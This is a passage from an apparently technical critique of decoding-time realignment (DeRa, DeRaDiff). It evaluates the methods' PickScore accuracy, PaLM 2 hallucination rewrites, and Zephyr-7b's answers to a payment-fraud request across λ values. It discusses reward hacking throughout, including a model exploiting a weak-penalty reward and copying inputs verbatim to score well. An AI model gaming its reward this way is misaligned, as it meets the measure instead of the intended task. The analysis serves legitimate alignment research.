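| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 |
| 2000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.2921 |
| 5000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2916 | 0.2911 |
| 8000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2910 | 0.2902 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 |

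The PickScore error was at most 0.14% for λ up to 1, but reached 1.35% above that. For comparison, the highest and lowest PickScores among the trained models from β = 1,000 to β = 10,000 are only 0.26% apart. Guessing that every model from β = 5,000 upwards scores the same as the β = 2,000 model would give an average error of about 0.00027, compared with about 0.00023 for the mixture.

*DeRaDiff* reports a typical PickScore error of about 20% of the standard deviation of the scores, for λ up to 1 and across all starting models. Most of that standard deviation comes from the β = 500 model, which scored much worse than the rest. Among the other five models, the standard deviation is about 0.0002, less than the typical error of 0.00028. PickScore therefore can't show whether the method would find the best of these five strengths, but the choice hardly matters because they are almost equally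 good.

DeRa correctly identified β = 500 as the one strength to avoid, since all three scores dropped there for both the mixture and the trained model. On HPS v2, the mixture also ranked all six strengths in the right order. On PickScore, the mixture's score fell at β = 1000 but the trained model's didn't, so a developer relying on the mixture might have chosen a stronger penalty than necessary. This error is typical of extrapolation. Across all starting models, the average PickScore error was 0.15% for λ up to 1 and 2.1% above 1, where the mixture usually scored too low. DeRa erred in the opposite direction on Qwen2.5-7B, so no general rule can correct extrapolated scores.

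Two other papers tested the same idea on image models. *Diffusion Blend* used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that its average reward closely followed that of models fine-tuned separately at each strength. It also bounds the error of one of the method's approximations. The bound grows as the penalty becomes very small, which is another reason to distrust large λ. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) compared its samples with the theoretical optimum rather than with retrained models, and found a close match in a small demonstration. That result supports the formula, but it doesn't show how well the method predicts the outcome of imperfect training.

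Since interpolation was more accurate than extrapolation for SDXL, it may be best to train the first model with a penalty weaker than the likely optimum and search only between λ = 0 and λ = 1. *DeRaDiff* automates this search in an appendix by fitting a statistical model to the scores of the λ values tried so far and using it to choose the next one.

The risk is that a model trained with a weak penalty has already learned to exploit the reward. *DeRaDiff* tested this by using models trained at β = 250, 500 and 750, all of which showed signs of reward hacking, to imitate the model trained at β = 2000. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, fell from 73.0 to 50.7 for β = 250, from 61.6 to 47.1 for β = 500 and from 50.0 to 48.4 for β = 750. The mixture brought even the worst model about as close to the target as the mildest. Part of the remaining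 distance probably comes from the small sample, because with only 1,000 prompts the distance is well above zero even between two batches from the same model. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the reward hacking remained.

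## Sample outputs on hallucination and refusal

The DeRa paper also describes two experiments that have no retrained model for comparison. In one, PaLM 2 rewrites lists of arguments as prose, and in the other, Zephyr-7b answers a harmful request. For each, Liu and colleagues show a few answers to a single prompt and describe how the answers change with λ.

### Rewriting arguments without adding to them

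In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up relevant text and a language model writes an answer from it. The model may hallucinate, which here means adding content that isn't in the retrieved text. Liu and colleagues gave PaLM 2 arguments for and against a proposal and asked it to rewrite them as natural prose without adding anything.

The DeRa researchers first trained one copy of PaLM 2 as a reward model, using rewrites that people had labeled 1 if free of hallucinations and 0 if not. The paper gives a total of 1,888 examples, but its counts of 723 for training, 242 for validation and 223 for evaluation add up to 1,188, so one of these figures is probably a typo. Of the training examples, 388 contained hallucinations. The reward model's ROC-AUC on the evaluation examples was 0.986, meaning it would score a random faithful rewrite above a random hallucinated one 98.6% of the time.

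The researchers then aligned a second copy of PaLM 2 with this reward at β = 0.1. They had only 91 examples for reinforcement learning, with 60 for training, 20 for validation and 11 for evaluation. They consider this enough because they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A later study of PaLM 2, which shares two co-authors with the DeRa paper, gives this some support. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained on 300 examples and found that models tuned with LoRA did about as well on new topics as on familiar ones, while models with all their weights trained did worse on new topics.

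Liu and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0.011 to 10, corresponding to strengths from about 9 down to 0.01. They show answers at three of these values, all on whether bankruptcy should clear student debt. PaLM 2 received one argument in favor, that it is unfair to deny these borrowers a benefit open to all other debtors, and one against, that clearing the debt would be only a temporary fix for inflated college costs.

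- At λ = 0.011, the answer included both arguments but added others, such as the claim that student debt hits low-income borrowers hardest.
- At λ = 2, the displayed text contained only the two arguments, joined by short linking phrases.
- At λ = 5, PaLM 2 copied both arguments word for word, with a stray number and bits of formatting between them.

Even at λ = 2, PaLM 2 took most of its wording directly from the list. From λ = 2 to λ = 5, the main changes are that the linking phrases disappear and the stray text appears. The paper doesn't show an answer at λ = 1, so readers can't tell whether the aligned model was already faithful without DeRa. It also cuts parts of the first two answers, so readers can't check that the whole answer at λ = 2 was free of additions.

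### How much one example can show

In the student-debt example, DeRa produces a faithful rewrite at one value of λ and a broken one at another. Sampling is random, so a second answer at the same λ might be different, and the example can't establish how often either result occurs.

An earlier study with some of the same researchers gives an idea of how easily such an example could arise by luck. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) had a different Google model do a similar rewriting task and found errors in 20% of the answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If each PaLM 2 answer had a 20% chance of adding an argument, whatever the value of λ, a given prompt would produce a hallucination at λ = 0.011 and a clean answer at λ = 2 about 16% of the time. With 11 prompts, the chance of at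 least one such pair would be 85%. Liu and colleagues don't say how they chose their example.

The DeRa paper reports no hallucination rate at any λ, although its appendix describes an automatic way to measure one. A language model sees six worked examples and then judges whether a rewrite contains additional points. The first version of the paper said that the researchers applied DeRa "to mitigate hallucination", while the second calls the result a qualitative example. The second description fits the evidence better, since a claim of mitigation needs a measured reduction.

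The 11 evaluation prompts would have been too few for a precise measurement. Even with no hallucinations in 11 answers, the true rate could be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. More prompts would have been easy to make. Chang and colleagues took arguments on 72 topics from ProCon, a website that lists the pros and cons of public debates, and sampled up to 18 combinations of arguments per topic.

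Hoffmann and colleagues tested their models on 1,190 questions and rated the answers with an automatic rater, which agreed with human labels on 95% of 300 answers. They also printed answers to five questions chosen in a single random draw. Those samples illustrate a measured result, whereas the DeRa paper's only evidence for its hallucination experiment is the student-debt answers.

A hallucination rate alone would miss some failures. The reward and the automatic rater both check only for additions, so an answer can pass even if it leaves out one side of the debate or copies the list of arguments. Chang and colleagues count a missing argument as a separate kind of error. They also tested the share of an answer's words that appear in the arguments, a simple measure that requires no training. A low share suggests hallucination, which the measure detected with a ROC-AUC of 0.84. A share close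 to 100% would suggest copying, so plotting the share against λ could have shown both problems in the student-debt example.

### Zephyr's answers to a harmful request

In the second demonstration, Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7b for help with a form of payment fraud. At λ = 0 the model gave a list of steps. At λ = 1/6 it wrote that it didn't condone crime, but offered a general overview anyway. At λ = 1 it refused and warned of the legal consequences. At λ = 10 it still refused, but some words ran together and capital letters appeared in the middle of sentences.

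The answers at 0 and 1 come from the two published models, so only those at 1/6 and 10 show the effect of mixing. The answer at 1/6 shows that DeRa can produce behavior between that of the two models. It also shows that a partly aligned model may add a disclaimer to a harmful answer instead of making it less harmful.

The figure shows answers at λ = 0, 1/6, 1 and 10, but the accompanying section lists 0, 1/6, 1, 5 and 100. The displayed text breaks down at 10, which the section doesn't list, and the paper shows no answers at 5 or 100. Readers therefore can't tell where between 1 and 10 the breakdown starts. The MT-Bench sweep doesn't show this either, because it stopped at 2.

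One refusal is also weak evidence about how safe the aligned model is. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, removing the built-in alignment of the training datasets raised the model's MT-Bench score, so refusing harmful requests was probably not a priority in training. Zephyr might have answered a different request, or the same request on another try.

### Why the text breaks down at high λ

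Liu and colleagues interpret the copying at λ = 5 as reward hacking. This is plausible, since copying is the safest way to avoid adding anything. But faithful prose should also get the full reward of 1, and if the reward model gave exactly 1 to both copies and faithful prose, the theoretical optimum would not favor copies at any β, just as in the length task.

Reward hacking can explain the copying only if the reward model scores copies higher than faithful prose, though a small difference would be enough. If copies scored 0.99 and faithful prose 0.95, the optimum would favor copies by an extra factor of 1.5 at λ = 1, 7.4 at λ = 5 and 55 at λ = 10. The researchers could have checked this with the reward model they already had, but the paper reports no scores for the two kinds of answer.

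Even with a perfect reward and perfect training, DeRa's token-by-token rule could also cause copying, because of its bias above λ = 1 against tokens whose continuations vary in reward. An answer that starts as prose may or may not go on to hallucinate, while one that starts by copying is likely to stay faithful. Suppose the first token decides between the two, the reference model copies 5% of the time, and copies never hallucinate. The share of copies would then depend on how often prose hallucinates under the reference model:

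| λ | Exact, prose hallucinates 20% of the time | DeRa, 20% | Exact, prose hallucinates 50% of the time | DeRa, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 14% | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 6% | 33% | 10% | 98% |

The exact optimum barely changes above λ = 1, because hallucinations have almost disappeared by then, but DeRa keeps increasing the advantage that copying had at λ = 1. A model retrained at β = 0.02 could therefore write ordinary prose where DeRa at λ = 5 copies the list.

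The stray text is harder to explain by reward hacking. If rewards stay between 0 and 1 and faithful prose scores 0.95, garbled text can score at most 0.05 more. At λ = 5, the odds of garbled text relative to faithful prose would then be at most 12 times what they were under the reference model, so text that the reference model almost never writes would still be very rare.

A more likely cause is the effect of extrapolation on rare tokens. The run-together words in Zephyr's refusal fit this explanation, because tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Suppose both models give the correct form a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives the form without a space 0.0001 and the aligned model gives it 0.0003. If these were the only two options, DeRa would pick the wrong form 0.1% of the time at λ = 2, 2.6% at λ = 5 and 87% at λ = 10.

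The location of PaLM 2's stray text is also consistent with this explanation. It appears between the two copied arguments, where the model has no source text to follow. While copying, both models are probably nearly certain of the next token, so mixing them changes little. Between the arguments, many tokens are possible, and small differences matter more. Once a stray token appears, both models continue from text unlike their training data, which makes further errors more likely.

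Zephyr's sampling settings probably affected when its text broke down. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens, and considered only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the example above, top-p sampling would remove the wrong form at λ = 5, because the correct form alone has more than 95% of the probability. It wouldn't help at λ = 10, because the wrong form is more likely there. A filter based on the aligned model's probabilities, applied before mixing, would remove the wrong form at any λ.

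To save memory, the researchers also loaded both Zephyr models with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which introduces small errors into the logits. At λ = 10, the error in the mixture is ten times the aligned model's error minus nine times the reference model's. Identical errors would mostly cancel out, but independent errors of equal size would typically combine to about 13 times the error of one model. Rounding may therefore have contributed to the garbled refusal, but the paper mentions no rounding for PaLM 2, whose text broke down at only λ = 5.

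A model can still work at a large λ. When Zhu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate DeRa at λ = 10 instead of 2, it solved 81.6% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 80.2% for the reference model and 85.2% for the aligned model. This is a milder test than sampling from the mixture, because the model trained only briefly and on existing solutions, so stray tokens from earlier steps couldn't affect it.

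Training a model with a weak penalty can itself make its output worse. When Zhu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the first-turn MT-Bench score by 3.9 points at β = 0.005, but by only 0.4 points at β = 0.01. A PaLM 2 or Zephyr model retrained with a weak penalty might therefore also have produced poor text, for reasons unrelated to DeRa.

Comparing DeRa with a retrained model at the same strength would help separate these causes. This would have required another training run at β = 0.02 for PaLM 2, but the relevant runs already exist for Zephyr. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a guide from Hugging Face, describes DPO runs on the same reference model and preference data at β = 0.01 and from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. These include 0.6 and 0.01, the strengths that DeRa imitates at λ = 1/6 and λ = 10. According to the guide, 0.01 can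 be effective in some configurations, which suggests that such a weak penalty doesn't necessarily garble a model's text. Sampling many answers from the two retrained models and from DeRa would show whether they refuse equally often and whether the run-together words appear only with DeRa.
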